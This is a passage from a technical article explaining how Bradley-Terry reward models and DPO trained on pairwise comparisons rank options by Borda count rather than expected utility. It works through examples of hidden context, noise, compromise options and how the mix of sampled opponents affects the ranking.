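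The formula uses the schedule of games and each player's total wins, but not who beat whom. If the win rates in the grant example were 70% between neighbouring options and 90% between the extremes, instead of 80% throughout, every option would have the same average, so the fitted scores would be identical. Fang and colleagues mention a related result, that among all sets of pairwise win rates with the same averages, the Bradley-Terry model gives the one with the highest total entropy, which means the outcomes are as uncertain overall as the averages allow.

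Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952, and it took their name, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts. Halpern and colleagues list Ford (1957) as another independent source of the identity and say that Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983) restated it. They credit the statement closest to the modern theorem to Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*.

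In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) showed that Borda count and Bradley-Terry both find an optimal ranking under a "low-noise" condition, which is weaker than assuming that the Bradley-Terry model is true. They found this more surprising for Bradley-Terry than for Borda count. The theorem explains the Bradley-Terry result, because both methods give the same order in a balanced design and one therefore finds an optimal ranking whenever the other does.

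Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied the result to hidden context. The algebra needed little change, since the proof assumes nothing about where the win rates come from, but the interpretation changed. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, the Borda count is another way to recover the order of the true strengths. When the win rates combine the choices of people with different preferences, there may be no such strengths, and the Borda count is one of several possible ways to combine those preferences.

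### The closest Bradley-Terry model to the data

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the same fit in terms of individual win rates. Their result splits the loss into two parts, much as the squared error of a rating splits into a variance and a squared distance. For an observed win rate $p$ and a predicted win rate $s$,

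$$-p\log s-(1-p)\log(1-s) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,s),$$

where $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of the comparison and

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,s)=p\log\frac{p}{s}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-s}$$

is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $s=p$ and positive otherwise. The scores can't change the entropy, so training minimizes the average KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The fitted model is the KL projection of the true win rates onto the Bradley-Terry family, meaning the member of the family that is closest to them by this measure.

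In the grant example, each comparison has an entropy of 0.500, and the fitted model's errors on individual pairs add only 0.017 to the average loss. A model that predicted 50% for every pair would have a loss of 0.693. A developer who looked only at the loss would think the fitted model was close to the best possible, although it ranks the options in the reverse order of their expected utility.

The projection is exact if the true win rates already fit a Bradley-Terry model. This requires the odds of $a$ against $c$ to equal the odds of $a$ against $b$ times the odds of $b$ against $c$. The grant example breaks this rule because the odds are 4 to 1 for all three pairs. Pukdee and colleagues show that win rates fit the model if and only if they could have come from drawing the winner and the loser independently, from a "good" distribution and a "bad" one. Developers who generate pairs this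 way, with separate sources for winners and losers, meet the condition automatically.

When people have different preferences, their combined choices usually don't follow a Bradley-Terry model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the combined population may not follow one even if every group of users does. Counting parameters suggests why. Ten options have 45 win rates, but a Bradley-Terry model has only nine free score differences to match them. In an extreme case, three equal groups rank the options $a,b,c$; $b,c,a$; and $c,a,b$. Then $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each two-thirds of the time. Every option has a Borda count of 0.5, so the fitted scores are all equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

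### Binary answers cause the difference from regression

Changing the loss and the type of answer separately shows that the difference comes from using comparisons instead of ratings, not from the logistic loss. They have to be changed separately because, so far, ratings have gone with squared error and comparisons with logistic loss.

First keep the comparisons and change the loss. Record each result as $Y=+1$ if $a$ wins, $-1$ if $b$ wins and 0 for a tie, and fit $v(a)-v(b)$ to $Y$ by least squares. The average of $Y$ is $2p(a,b)-1$. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, setting the derivative to zero gives

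$$\sum_{b}\big(v(a)-v(b)\big)=\sum_b\big(2p(a,b)-1\big).$$

The overall level of the scores is arbitrary, so we can make them add up to zero. The left-hand side is then $n\,v(a)$, and

$$v(a) = 2\,BC(a)-1.$$

Least squares therefore also ranks by Borda count, and here the scores are even a linear function of it.

Now suppose annotators report how much better one option is than the other, so that $Y=u(a,z)-u(b,z)$. The same calculation gives $v(a)=\bar u(a)-m$, where $m$ is the mean expected utility of all the options. So $v$ now ranks the options by expected utility, although every judgement still compares two options.

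Logistic loss can also recover this ranking if the answers are graded. Suppose no difference in utility is larger than $M$, and replace the win-or-lose label with

$$y = \frac12+\frac{u(a,z)-u(b,z)}{2M},$$

which is a number between 0 and 1. The derivation above goes through with the average label in place of the win rate. An option's average label rises in a straight line with its expected utility, so the scores follow expected utility. With $M=10$ and no penalty, the four combinations give these scores in the grant example.

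| Loss | Answers | Explain the grant | One-line link | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Win or lose | −0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Squared error | Win or lose | −0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Logistic | Graded | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.13 |
| Squared error | Graded | 0.53 | 0.13 | −0.67 |

Changing the loss only changes the size of the scores, while changing the answers reverses their order. Graded answers would still depend on everyone using the scale in the same way, as ratings do.

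The choice of loss can change the ranking. If a developer replaces the logistic function with the normal distribution function and again maximizes the likelihood, the slope for each pair is the predicted win rate minus the observed win rate, multiplied by a weight that grows as the prediction becomes more lopsided. The errors then cancel only after they are weighted, so the ranking can differ from the Borda count. Whichever link function the developer chooses, the ranking still depends only on win rates and therefore doesn't capture strength of preference.

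### Training a chatbot directly on comparisons

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot itself on comparisons. In standard RLHF, the developer looks for a chatbot that gets high rewards without moving too far from a reference model. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ be the probability that the reference model gives answer $a$, and let $\beta$ set the penalty for moving away from it. The best achievable chatbot gives answer $a$ with probability

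$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{v(a)/\beta}.$$

Solving for the reward gives $v(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$ plus a constant. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constant cancels because the loss depends only on differences between rewards. DPO then adjusts the chatbot's probabilities instead of a separate set of scores.

The theorem therefore also applies to DPO. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the ratio $\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ ranks answers in the same order as their Borda count against the answers sampled for the dataset. They add that a related method, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the Borda count itself as its objective. Halpern and colleagues derive the same ordering for RLHF with a separate reward model, so switching to DPO doesn't change how training combines conflicting preferences.

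The ratio of each answer's probability after training to its probability under the reference model ranks the answers by Borda count, but the trained probabilities may not. Suppose the reference model explains the grant 80% of the time, gives the link 10% and leaves the grant out 10%. With the scores from the grant example and $\beta=1$, the trained chatbot explains the grant 45% of the time, gives the link 15% and leaves the grant out 40%. The explanation has the lowest Borda count and the lowest ratio, but it is still the most common answer. With $\beta=0.25$, the chatbot leaves the grant out about 98% of the time.

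### Taking a majority vote first

If several annotators judge each pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. This replaces every win rate above one half with 1 and every win rate below it with 0. By the same derivation, an option's average predicted win rate then equals the share of majority contests it wins, so the model ranks options by the Copeland rule. Without the penalty, an option that wins all its contests would get an infinite score, so the fit often needs it.

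Borda count and Copeland can choose different winners. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order $a,b,c$ and the other 40% rank them $b,c,a$. Answer $a$ wins both its contests by 60% to 40%, so it comes first under Copeland. But $b$ beats $c$ every time, so $b$ has the higher Borda count, 0.63 to 0.57 for $a$.

In practice, majority votes come from a few annotators, and the result can lie between the two rules. If three new annotators judge each pair, the majority favours $a$ over $b$ in about 65% of votes, and the model still ranks $b$ first. With five annotators, the figure rises to 68%, and the model ranks $a$ first. The number of annotators per pair looks like a quality-control decision, but it can change which answer the model ranks first.

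The Bradley-Terry ranking and Borda count can both be computed from win rates alone, but many other voting rules need full rankings. Suppose one person ranks three options $b,a,c$ and another ranks them $c,a,b$. Every pair is split evenly, and $b$ and $c$ each get one first place. If the rankings are $a,b,c$ and $c,b,a$ instead, every pair is still split evenly, but $a$ and $c$ get the first places. The two cases produce the same comparison data, so no method can use that data to count first places. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among rules that give points for each position in a ranking, only Borda count, up to rescaling, can be computed from win rates.

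### When options share parameters

If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, a Bradley-Terry model with a free score for each option always ranks $a$ above $b$. Anyone who ranks $b$ above some other option also ranks $a$ above it, so $a$ does at least as well as $b$ against every other option. Since $a$ also beats $b$ directly, it has the higher Borda count.

This guarantee can fail when options share parameters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models that score an option by a weighted sum of its features. They start with three options whose two feature values are $(2,1)$ for $a$, $(1,1)$ for $b$ and $(0,0)$ for $c$. A majority ranks them $a,b,c$, and everyone else ranks them in reverse. Each option also has a near-copy. The near-copy of $c$ is $c'$, at $(-\varepsilon,\delta\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is very small and $\delta$ is between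 0 and 1. Everyone prefers $c'$ to $c$.

With feature weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the score of $c'$ minus the score of $c$ is

$$\varepsilon\,(\delta\theta_2-\theta_1).$$

The model ranks this pair correctly only if $\theta_2$ is more than $1/\delta$ times as large as $\theta_1$. But comparisons among the more widely separated options largely determine the weights. If the majority is 80%, the win rates among $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the same as in the grant example, and the best weights are close to $\theta_1=0.97$ and $\theta_2=0$. The model then ranks $c$ above $c'$, even though every annotator prefers $c'$. This unanimous comparison has almost no influence on the weights because the two options' features are so similar that even a large change in the weights would barely separate their scores.

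A different choice of weights would put every pair in the majority's order, including this one. The model class can therefore represent a better ranking, but those weights give a higher loss because they fit the gaps between the other options badly. Ge and colleagues prove that the problem affects a broad family of convex losses, including hinge loss, so switching from logistic loss to another of these would not fix it. They also show that taking majority votes first doesn't guarantee unanimity, because every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice in each pair violates it on some data.

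Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result beyond linear models. These are existence proofs built from carefully placed options, and they do not show how often a trained reward model contradicts a unanimous preference. In this construction, the mistaken gap is also tiny, about $0.97\varepsilon$. But once a model has to generalize from one answer to another, as developers train reward models to do, the Borda theorem no longer guarantees that it will rank options correctly even when the preference is unanimous.

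## When do the two rankings agree, and when do they diverge?

In the ideal case, whether expected utility and Borda count give the same ranking depends only on how utilities vary across hidden contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a link between Borda counts and percentiles that makes this easier to work out, because Borda count can then be written, like expected utility, as an average over contexts.

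### Borda count is an average percentile

Fix one context $z$, and let $F_z(x)$ be the share of options worth less than $x$ in that context, plus half the share worth exactly $x$. Then $F_z(u(a,z))$ is the percentile rank of option $a$ for a person in context $z$. It is also $a$'s average result against all the options in that context, if a win counts as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0. Borda count averages the same results over contexts first and over opponents second. The order of averaging makes no difference, so

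$$BC(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big], \qquad\text{while}\qquad \bar u(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[u(a,z)\big].$$

Regression ranks options by their average utility across contexts, and Bradley-Terry ranks them by their average utility percentile. With three options and no ties, a person's favourite always gets 5/6, their second choice 1/2 and their last choice 1/6, no matter how much better the favourite is than the second choice. The percentiles in each context also add up to $n/2$, so a person with a lot at stake has no more total influence than one who hardly cares.

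If a person's utilities for the options are roughly normally distributed, the percentile curve is S-shaped. Moving an option from the mean to one standard deviation above it adds 34 percentile points. The next adds 14, and the one after that adds 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that Borda count tends to give less weight to very high and very low utilities than regression does.

Percentiles give extreme utilities less weight only if few options have them, because a percentile counts only how many options lie below a given utility. Suppose half the options are worth about 0 to someone and the other half about 10. The percentile curve is then steep at both ends and flat in the middle, so a small improvement within one of the clusters can move an option past more of the others than an improvement from 1 to 9 would.

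The identity also gives a simple condition for agreement. Suppose that in every context the options are evenly spaced in utility, with the same step $\delta$. An option with $k$ others below it is worth $\ell_z + k\delta$, where $\ell_z$ is the utility of the worst option, and its percentile is $(k+\tfrac12)/n$. The percentile is therefore

$$F_z(u(a,z)) = \frac{u(a,z)-\ell_z}{n\delta}+\frac{1}{2n}.$$

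Averaging the right-hand side over contexts gives a constant plus $\bar u(a)/(n\delta)$, so the two rankings are the same. This holds even if people disagree completely about the order of the options and some people like every option more than other people do. But they must all care equally about each step, and in the grant example they don't.

### When every option divides people in the same way

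Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings also agree if the deviations of different options' utilities from their own means are independent and have the same distribution. The deviation of option $a$ in context $z$ is $\epsilon(a) = u(a,z)-\bar u(a)$.

To see why, consider $a$ against some other option $c$. Option $a$ wins when $\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(a)$ is less than $\bar u(a)-\bar u(c)$. Under the theorem's assumptions, the difference between two deviations has the same distribution for every pair of options. Let $G(t)$ be the probability that this difference is below $t$, counting ties as half. Then

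$$BC(a) = \frac1n\sum_c G\big(\bar u(a)-\bar u(c)\big).$$

Here too each option is compared once with itself, which contributes $G(0)=\tfrac12$. Because $G$ never decreases, an option with a higher expected utility does at least as well against every opponent. It does strictly better overall if $G$ rises immediately to the right of 0.

This last requirement follows from the theorem's other assumptions, although the theorem lists it separately. If we divide the number line into intervals shorter than any given gap, at least one interval contains a deviation with positive probability $q$. Two independent deviations then both fall in that interval, and so are closer together than the gap, with probability at least $q^2$.

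In effect, $G$ is a link function for the whole population, applied to differences in expected utility. The fitted model uses the logistic function and $G$ may be a different function, but both are increasing, so the fitted model preserves the order of expected utilities.

The assumptions can be weakened, because the proof works whenever the difference between two deviations has the same distribution for every ordered pair of options. For example, deviations are dependent if some people like every option more than others do, but this shifts all of a person's deviations by the same amount, which cancels in every comparison.

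The two rankings are most likely to agree when hidden context is mainly noise. If annotators want the same thing from an answer, make random errors, and find all the answers about equally hard to judge, their errors should be distributed similarly for each answer. But a long technical answer may be harder to judge than a short one, in which case the spread of random errors differs between them.

The assumption of identical distributions is much less realistic when the hidden context is a person's needs or values, because it would mean that every option divides people to the same degree. In the grant example, the utility of explaining the grant has a standard deviation of 4.4, while leaving the explanation out has a utility of 0 for everyone.

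The deviations are also probably not independent, because people who like one answer tend to like similar ones. This correlation alone can change the ranking. Suppose each option's deviation is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 1.05 for $c$, 1 for $a$ and 0.9 for $b$. Option $b$ is a slightly worse draft of $a$, so their deviations are identical, while $c$'s deviation is independent of theirs. Everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, but only 54% prefer $c$ to $b$, and 51% prefer $c$ to $a$. The Borda counts are 0.66 for $a$, 0.52 for $c$ and 0.32 for $b$. Option $a$ ranks first, even though its mean is lower than $c$'s, because it wins every comparison with $b$.

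### When choices are very noisy

So far, a person in a given context has always picked the option with the higher utility. Suppose instead that people choose with some randomness, and that the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ rises in a straight line with the difference in utility:

$$\Pr(a \text{ chosen over } b \mid z) = \frac12+\frac{u(a,z)-u(b,z)}{2M},$$

where $M$ is at least as large as any difference, so that the probability stays between 0 and 1. Averaging over contexts replaces each utility with its expected utility. Averaging over opponents then gives

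$$BC(a) = \frac12+\frac{\bar u(a)-m}{2M},$$

where $m$ is the mean expected utility of all the options. Borda count is now a linear function of expected utility, so the two rankings always agree, however much people differ. With enough data, these win-or-lose answers have the same averages as the graded answers of the previous section.

*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) uses this linear link with utilities between 0 and 1. The paper studies a system that repeatedly shows a user two options, such as two rankings of search results, and records only which one the user picks. With the linear link, algorithms built for numerical rewards can be reused, because the average result of a comparison rises linearly with an option's expected utility.

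As a description of people, the linear link is hard to believe. If the largest possible difference is 10, someone who prefers an option by 1 would choose it only 55% of the time. The link also has to have the same slope for everyone. If each person has their own value $M_z$, the win rate becomes

$$p(a,b)=\frac12+\mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{u(a,z)-u(b,z)}{2M_z}\right],$$

and more decisive people, whose $M_z$ is smaller, count for more.

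Some evidence suggests that choices carry information about strength of preference. In the small repeat test described in the first section, participants were more consistent about answers they had called "much better" than about those they had called "slightly better". If the original and repeat choices were independent draws with a fixed probability, participants would be picking the favoured answer about 85% of the time when they called it "much better" and 71% when they called it "slightly better". The sample is far too small to show whether the relationship is linear.

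Researchers usually assume that each person's choices follow a logistic curve. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, note that this curve is steepest when the difference in value between the two options is 0 and flattens on both sides. Near 0 it is almost straight. On the standard scale, a difference of 0.5 gives a 62.2% chance of choosing the better option, and a straight line with the same slope at 0 gives 62.5%. A difference of 2 gives 88.1%, while the line gives 100%. Increasing the difference from 2 to 10 adds less than 12 percentage points.

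In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the problem this curvature causes. They recall a simpler model by Caragiannis and Procaccia, in which each person votes for one option with a probability equal to its utility, so the vote totals are unbiased estimates of total utility. With the logistic curve they no longer are, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the same is true of any other nonlinear link.

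Noise can therefore make the two rankings agree. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size. The first group values options $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 6, 1 and 4, and the second values them at 3, 9 and 4. The table gives the Borda counts when people choose without error, when they follow the standard logistic curve, and when the noise is twice as large, which halves each difference in value before the curve is applied.

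| Option | Expected utility | Borda count, no noise | Standard noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 4.5 | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.513 |
| $b$ | 5 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.523 |
| $c$ | 4 | 0.500 | 0.468 | 0.464 |

Without noise, the groups cancel out in every comparison and all three options tie. With standard noise, $a$ comes first. With double the noise, the order matches expected utility, because more of the differences fall on the nearly straight part of the curve. Large noise also makes every option's total deviation look similar, which brings the data closer to meeting the conditions of the theorem above.

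The example shows that a developer who makes annotators more consistent, through training or clearer instructions, can move the ranking away from expected utility. This is not a good reason to recruit careless annotators, because as noise grows, the gaps between Borda counts shrink in inverse proportion to the noise, and the amount of data needed to detect them grows with the square of the noise.

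### Two options: the mean against the median

With only two options, $a$ and $b$, let $D = u(a,z)-u(b,z)$ be how much more a person values $a$ than $b$. Regression ranks $a$ first if the mean of $D$ is positive. Bradley-Terry ranks $a$ first if $D$ is positive more often than negative, which implies that the median of $D$ can't be negative. The methods disagree when the majority prefers one option but the minority prefers the other strongly enough that the mean favors it, as in the grant example.

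An option may also harm the minority. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people value answer $a$ at 0.5 and answer $b$ at 1, so they slightly prefer $b$. The other 10% also value $a$ at 0.5 but find $b$ offensive and value it at −10. The expected utility is 0.5 for $a$ and −0.1 for $b$. But even with logistic noise, $b$ wins 56% of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry ranks it first. If the offended group valued $b$ at −1,000, the win rate would hardly change.

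If $D$ has a symmetric distribution, its mean and median are equal, so the methods agree about the pair. The rankings of a larger set can still differ, even if the majority prefers the option with the higher expected utility in every pair.

### When every majority agrees with the mean

Siththaranjan and colleagues disprove this with a three-option example. Option $a$ is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. Option $b$ is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 1. Option $c$ is always worth 2. In their example, everyone who gets 10 from $a$ also gets 3 from $b$, so there are three kinds of people.

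| Share of people | Utility of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Percentile of $a$, $b$, $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10, 3, 2 | 5/6, 1/2, 1/6 |
| 30% | 0, 3, 2 | 1/6, 5/6, 1/2 |
| 10% | 0, 1, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 5/6 |
| Average | 6, 2.8, 2 | 0.57, 0.60, 0.33 |

Expected utility ranks $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ third. Majorities agree with this order in every pair: $a$ beats $b$ 60% of the time, $a$ beats $c$ 60% of the time, and $b$ beats $c$ 90% of the time. Yet $b$ has the highest Borda count. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores, with $c$ set to 0 and no penalty on large scores, are about 1.03 for $a$ and 1.17 for $b$. The fitted model therefore predicts that $a$ beats $b$ only 46% of the time.

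The comparisons with $c$ put $b$ ahead of $a$. $a$ beats $c$ 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score 0.41 above $c$'s, and $b$ beats $c$ 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score 2.20 above. These two results alone imply that $b$ is 1.79 ahead of $a$ and should beat it 86% of the time, but the direct comparison puts $a$ ahead by 0.41. No set of scores fits all three results, and the best fit puts $b$ ahead by about 0.15.

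The size of $a$'s large payoff affects only regression, because the percentiles, and therefore the Borda counts, are the same for any payoff above 3. If that payoff were 4, the expected utility of $a$ would be 2.4, and both methods would rank $b$ first. Above about 4.67, regression ranks $a$ first. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training would also put $a$ first here, since it wins both its contests, but would not change the order in the grant example.

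Option $a$ suffers because it has a much larger variance than its rivals. Skew isn't necessary, as an example with normal distributions shows. If the utilities are independent and normal with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, then

$$p(a,b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A large variance in either option makes the fraction smaller and pulls the win rate towards one half. Suppose $a$ has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 3, while $b$ and $c$ have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5. Then $a$ beats $b$ 53% of the time and $c$ 65% of the time, but $b$ beats $c$ 92% of the time. The Borda counts are 0.56 for $a$ and 0.63 for $b$.

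High variance moves all of an option's win rates towards one half, so it lowers the Borda count of an option that would otherwise win most of its comparisons and raises that of one that would otherwise lose most of them. If the three means were −1.2, −1 and 0, with the standard deviations unchanged, $a$ would have a higher Borda count than $b$ despite its lower mean.

### A synthetic experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theory by training a neural network on artificial comparisons. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the hidden context $z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An option $a$ below 0.8 is always worth $a$. An option $a$ of 0.8 or more is worth $2a$ if $z=1$ and nothing if $z=0$. The lower options could represent answers that are easy to judge, and the upper ones could represent answers whose value depends on something the learner can't see.

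The average of $2a$ and 0 is $a$, so each option $a$ on the line has expected utility $a$, and the best option is 1. The Borda count comes from comparing each option with a random opponent from the same line.

An option $a$ below 0.8 beats every smaller safe opponent, and these make up a share $a$ of the line. Risky opponents make up a share of 0.2, and the option loses to all of them if $z=1$ and beats them all if $z=0$, which adds 0.1 to its win rate on average.

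A risky option is worth at least 1.6 if $z=1$. It then beats every safe option and every smaller risky one, which together are again a share $a$ of the line. If $z=0$, it loses to the safe options and ties with the risky ones, and the ties are worth half of 0.2. Altogether,

$$BC(a) = \begin{cases} a+0.1 & \text{if } 0<a<0.8,\\[2pt] \tfrac12 a+0.05 & \text{if } a\ge 0.8.\end{cases}$$

The Borda count rises to almost 0.9 for options just below 0.8, drops to 0.45 at option 0.8 and then climbs slowly to 0.55 at option 1. Option 1 therefore has the same Borda count as option 0.45, although its expected utility is more than twice as high. A system that picked the option with the highest Borda count would choose one just below 0.8 and get a fifth less expected utility than the best option offers.

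If the risky options were worth $20a$ instead of $2a$ when $z=1$, their expected utility would be ten times as high, but their Borda counts would stay the same. Making $z=1$ more likely would raise them. If $z=1$ has probability $q$, the Borda count of option 1 is $0.1+0.9q$, and that of the best safe options approaches $1-0.2q$. Option 1 therefore has the highest Borda count only if $q$ is above about 82%, however much it is worth when $z=1$.

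The network's learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the expected utility. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the work, Hadfield-Menell (2023) described the learned curve as peaking just before the region with the extra noise. This is useful evidence because the network shares parameters between options, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. But the case is easy because a network can fit almost any curve when there is only one input, so the result doesn't show how closely a reward model for text would follow its Borda counts.

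### Compromise options

In the synthetic experiment, the safe options benefit because people agree about them. A compromise can benefit in the same way, even if it is hardly anyone's favourite. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common kinds of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The two rows with noise use the same logistic curves as before.

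| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for readers who want detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for readers who want brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for readers who want a medium length | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count, no noise | 0.444 | 0.611 | 0.444 |
| Borda count, standard noise | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |
| Borda count, double noise | 0.508 | 0.484 | 0.508 |

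The medium length has the lowest expected utility. If readers choose without error, two-thirds prefer it to a long summary and two-thirds prefer it to a short one, so it has the highest Borda count by a wide margin. Readers who want detail would gain 3 by getting a long summary instead of a medium one, but in a comparison this counts no more than the gain of 1 that other readers get from the medium one.

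Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". They assume standard logistic noise, under which the effect is tiny. The medium length wins 50.3% of its comparisons, and its fitted score is only about 0.013 higher than the others. Training would barely push a chatbot towards medium summaries, but the larger problem is that it would also fail to push the chatbot away from them. Doubling the noise reverses the Borda ranking, so the example is much stronger for careful annotators than for the noisy ones it assumes.

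The effect was clearer in a simulation with 40 possible answers arranged in a circle. Three equally common types of user had ideal answers at positions −10, 0 and 10, and average utility was highest near −10 and 10. A policy trained with DPO on these users' comparisons favored answers near 0 instead.

Halpern and colleagues describe the same tendency for Borda count in general, which favours broad acceptability over depth of support and ranks polarising answers lower. They add that the winner is a compromise to which no group strongly objects, but this is not always true. In the example of the offensive answer, Borda count picks the answer that a tenth of people strongly dislike. A compromise does well because most people place it fairly high, even if a small group places it last.

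### Signs of disagreement in real data

All of these examples use invented utilities, so they don't show how often the rankings diverge in practice. Shirali and colleagues looked for cases of divergence in Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They treated the answers to each question as the options and the respondents' political leaning as the hidden context. Within each political group, they inferred an answer's utility from how often people chose it, using a model in which more popular answers have higher utility.

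The two rankings agreed on most questions, possibly because the political groups often answered similarly, which leaves little hidden context to average over. One exception was a question to 5,101 people about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it was only the second or third most popular answer in each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. It was the most popular among Republicans and the second most popular among people with no stated leaning.

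This agreement should give a developer little reassurance. Nobody has to pick one survey answer on behalf of everyone, and the utilities come from how often people chose each answer, with no direct measure of how much they cared. Treating each political group as uniform also hides any minority within it that feels strongly. The agreement suggests that the rankings often coincide when groups have similar preferences, but it can't show how common such minorities are.

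A developer can look for a few warning signs before treating a Bradley-Terry ranking as a ranking by expected utility:

- A small group may have much more at stake than everyone else. Win-or-lose comparisons can't reveal this, so the developer would have to learn it from ratings, complaints or knowledge of who uses the system.
- An option may have about the same win rate against strong and weak opponents. This often means that its utility varies more than theirs. Option $a$ in the three-option example wins 60% of the time against both $b$ and $c$, even though $b$ nearly always beats $c$. In the synthetic experiment, option 1 wins exactly half its comparisons with every safe option except 0. Comparison data are enough to detect this pattern.
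- The difference between two options' utilities may be skewed, with a mean and a median of opposite signs. A sample of people who rate both options can be used to check this. A mean and a median are never more than one standard deviation apart, so if the mean difference is larger than its standard deviation, most people prefer the option with the higher mean. With three or more options, this settles the majority in each pair but not the Borda ranking.

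## Why does the comparison ranking depend on which options are compared?

A Borda count is an average over opponents, so it depends on which opponents an option meets. If a developer draws both options in each pair independently from a distribution $q$, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by

$$BC_q(a)=\sum_c q(c)\,p(a,c).$$

More data gives better estimates of the win rates $p(a,c)$, but it doesn't change $q$, which comes from how the developer chose the pairs.

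In the three-option example from the previous section, $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ 60% of the time, and $b$ beats $c$ 90% of the time. The difference between the two leading options is therefore

$$BC_q(a)-BC_q(b)=0.1\,\big(1-q(c)\big)-0.3\,q(c)=0.1-0.4\,q(c).$$

When all three options are equally common, $q(c)$ is one third and $b$ ranks first. If people's preferences stay the same but $c$ makes up less than a quarter of the sample, $a$ ranks first, as it does by expected utility.

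If $a$ does at least as well as $b$ against every opponent, no mix of opponents $q$ can put $b$ ahead. One option in every pair in the grant example has this advantage over the other, as is always the case when a single Bradley-Terry model describes the whole population. The mix matters when $a$ does better than $b$ against some opponents and worse against others. A developer can check for this using the win rates. The previous section's result for evenly spaced utilities also requires all opponents to be equally common, because otherwise a person's percentiles no longer rise in equal steps.

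In theory, a flexible rating regression doesn't depend on which other options are included, because it scores each option by the mean of its own ratings. But people may judge an answer against whatever else they have seen that day, so a mediocre answer can look good after ten bad ones. If people rate answers only relative to the others they see, an option's average rating depends on what those others are, just as its Borda count does.

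### A third answer can decide between two others

Shirali and colleagues show that a small change in the mix of comparisons can change the ranking. They use the two equally common groups from the previous section, who value answers $a$, $b$ and $c$ at (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4) and choose with standard logistic noise. Averaged over the two groups, $a$ beats $b$ in 49.8% of comparisons, $a$ beats $c$ in 57.5%, and $b$ beats $c$ in 52.0%. So $b$ narrowly beats $a$ directly, but $a$ does better than $b$ against $c$.

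Let $q$ now stand for $c$'s share of the sampled answers, with $a$ and $b$ sharing the rest equally. Then

$$BC(a)-BC(b)\approx -0.0021\,(1-q)+0.0545\,q,$$

which is zero at $q\approx 0.037$. Raising $c$'s share from 0.02 to 0.04 crosses this point and moves the top place from $b$ to $a$.

| Share of $c$ in the sample | Borda count of $a$ | Borda count of $b$ | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5005 | 0.5014 | $b$ |
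| 0.04 | 0.5020 | 0.5018 | $a$ |
| 1/3 | 0.524 | 0.507 | $a$ |

The expected utilities are 4.5, 5 and 4 throughout, so regression on ratings always ranks $b$ first. Near the crossing point, the margins are so small that a developer would need millions of comparisons to detect them, and training would hardly separate the two answers. With equal shares, the gap is 1.7 percentage points in the wrong direction.

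The crossing point also depends on how noisy people's choices are. If the noise doubles, $b$ stays first until $c$ makes up about 93% of the sample. This is why doubling the noise with equal shares moved $b$ into first place in the previous section.

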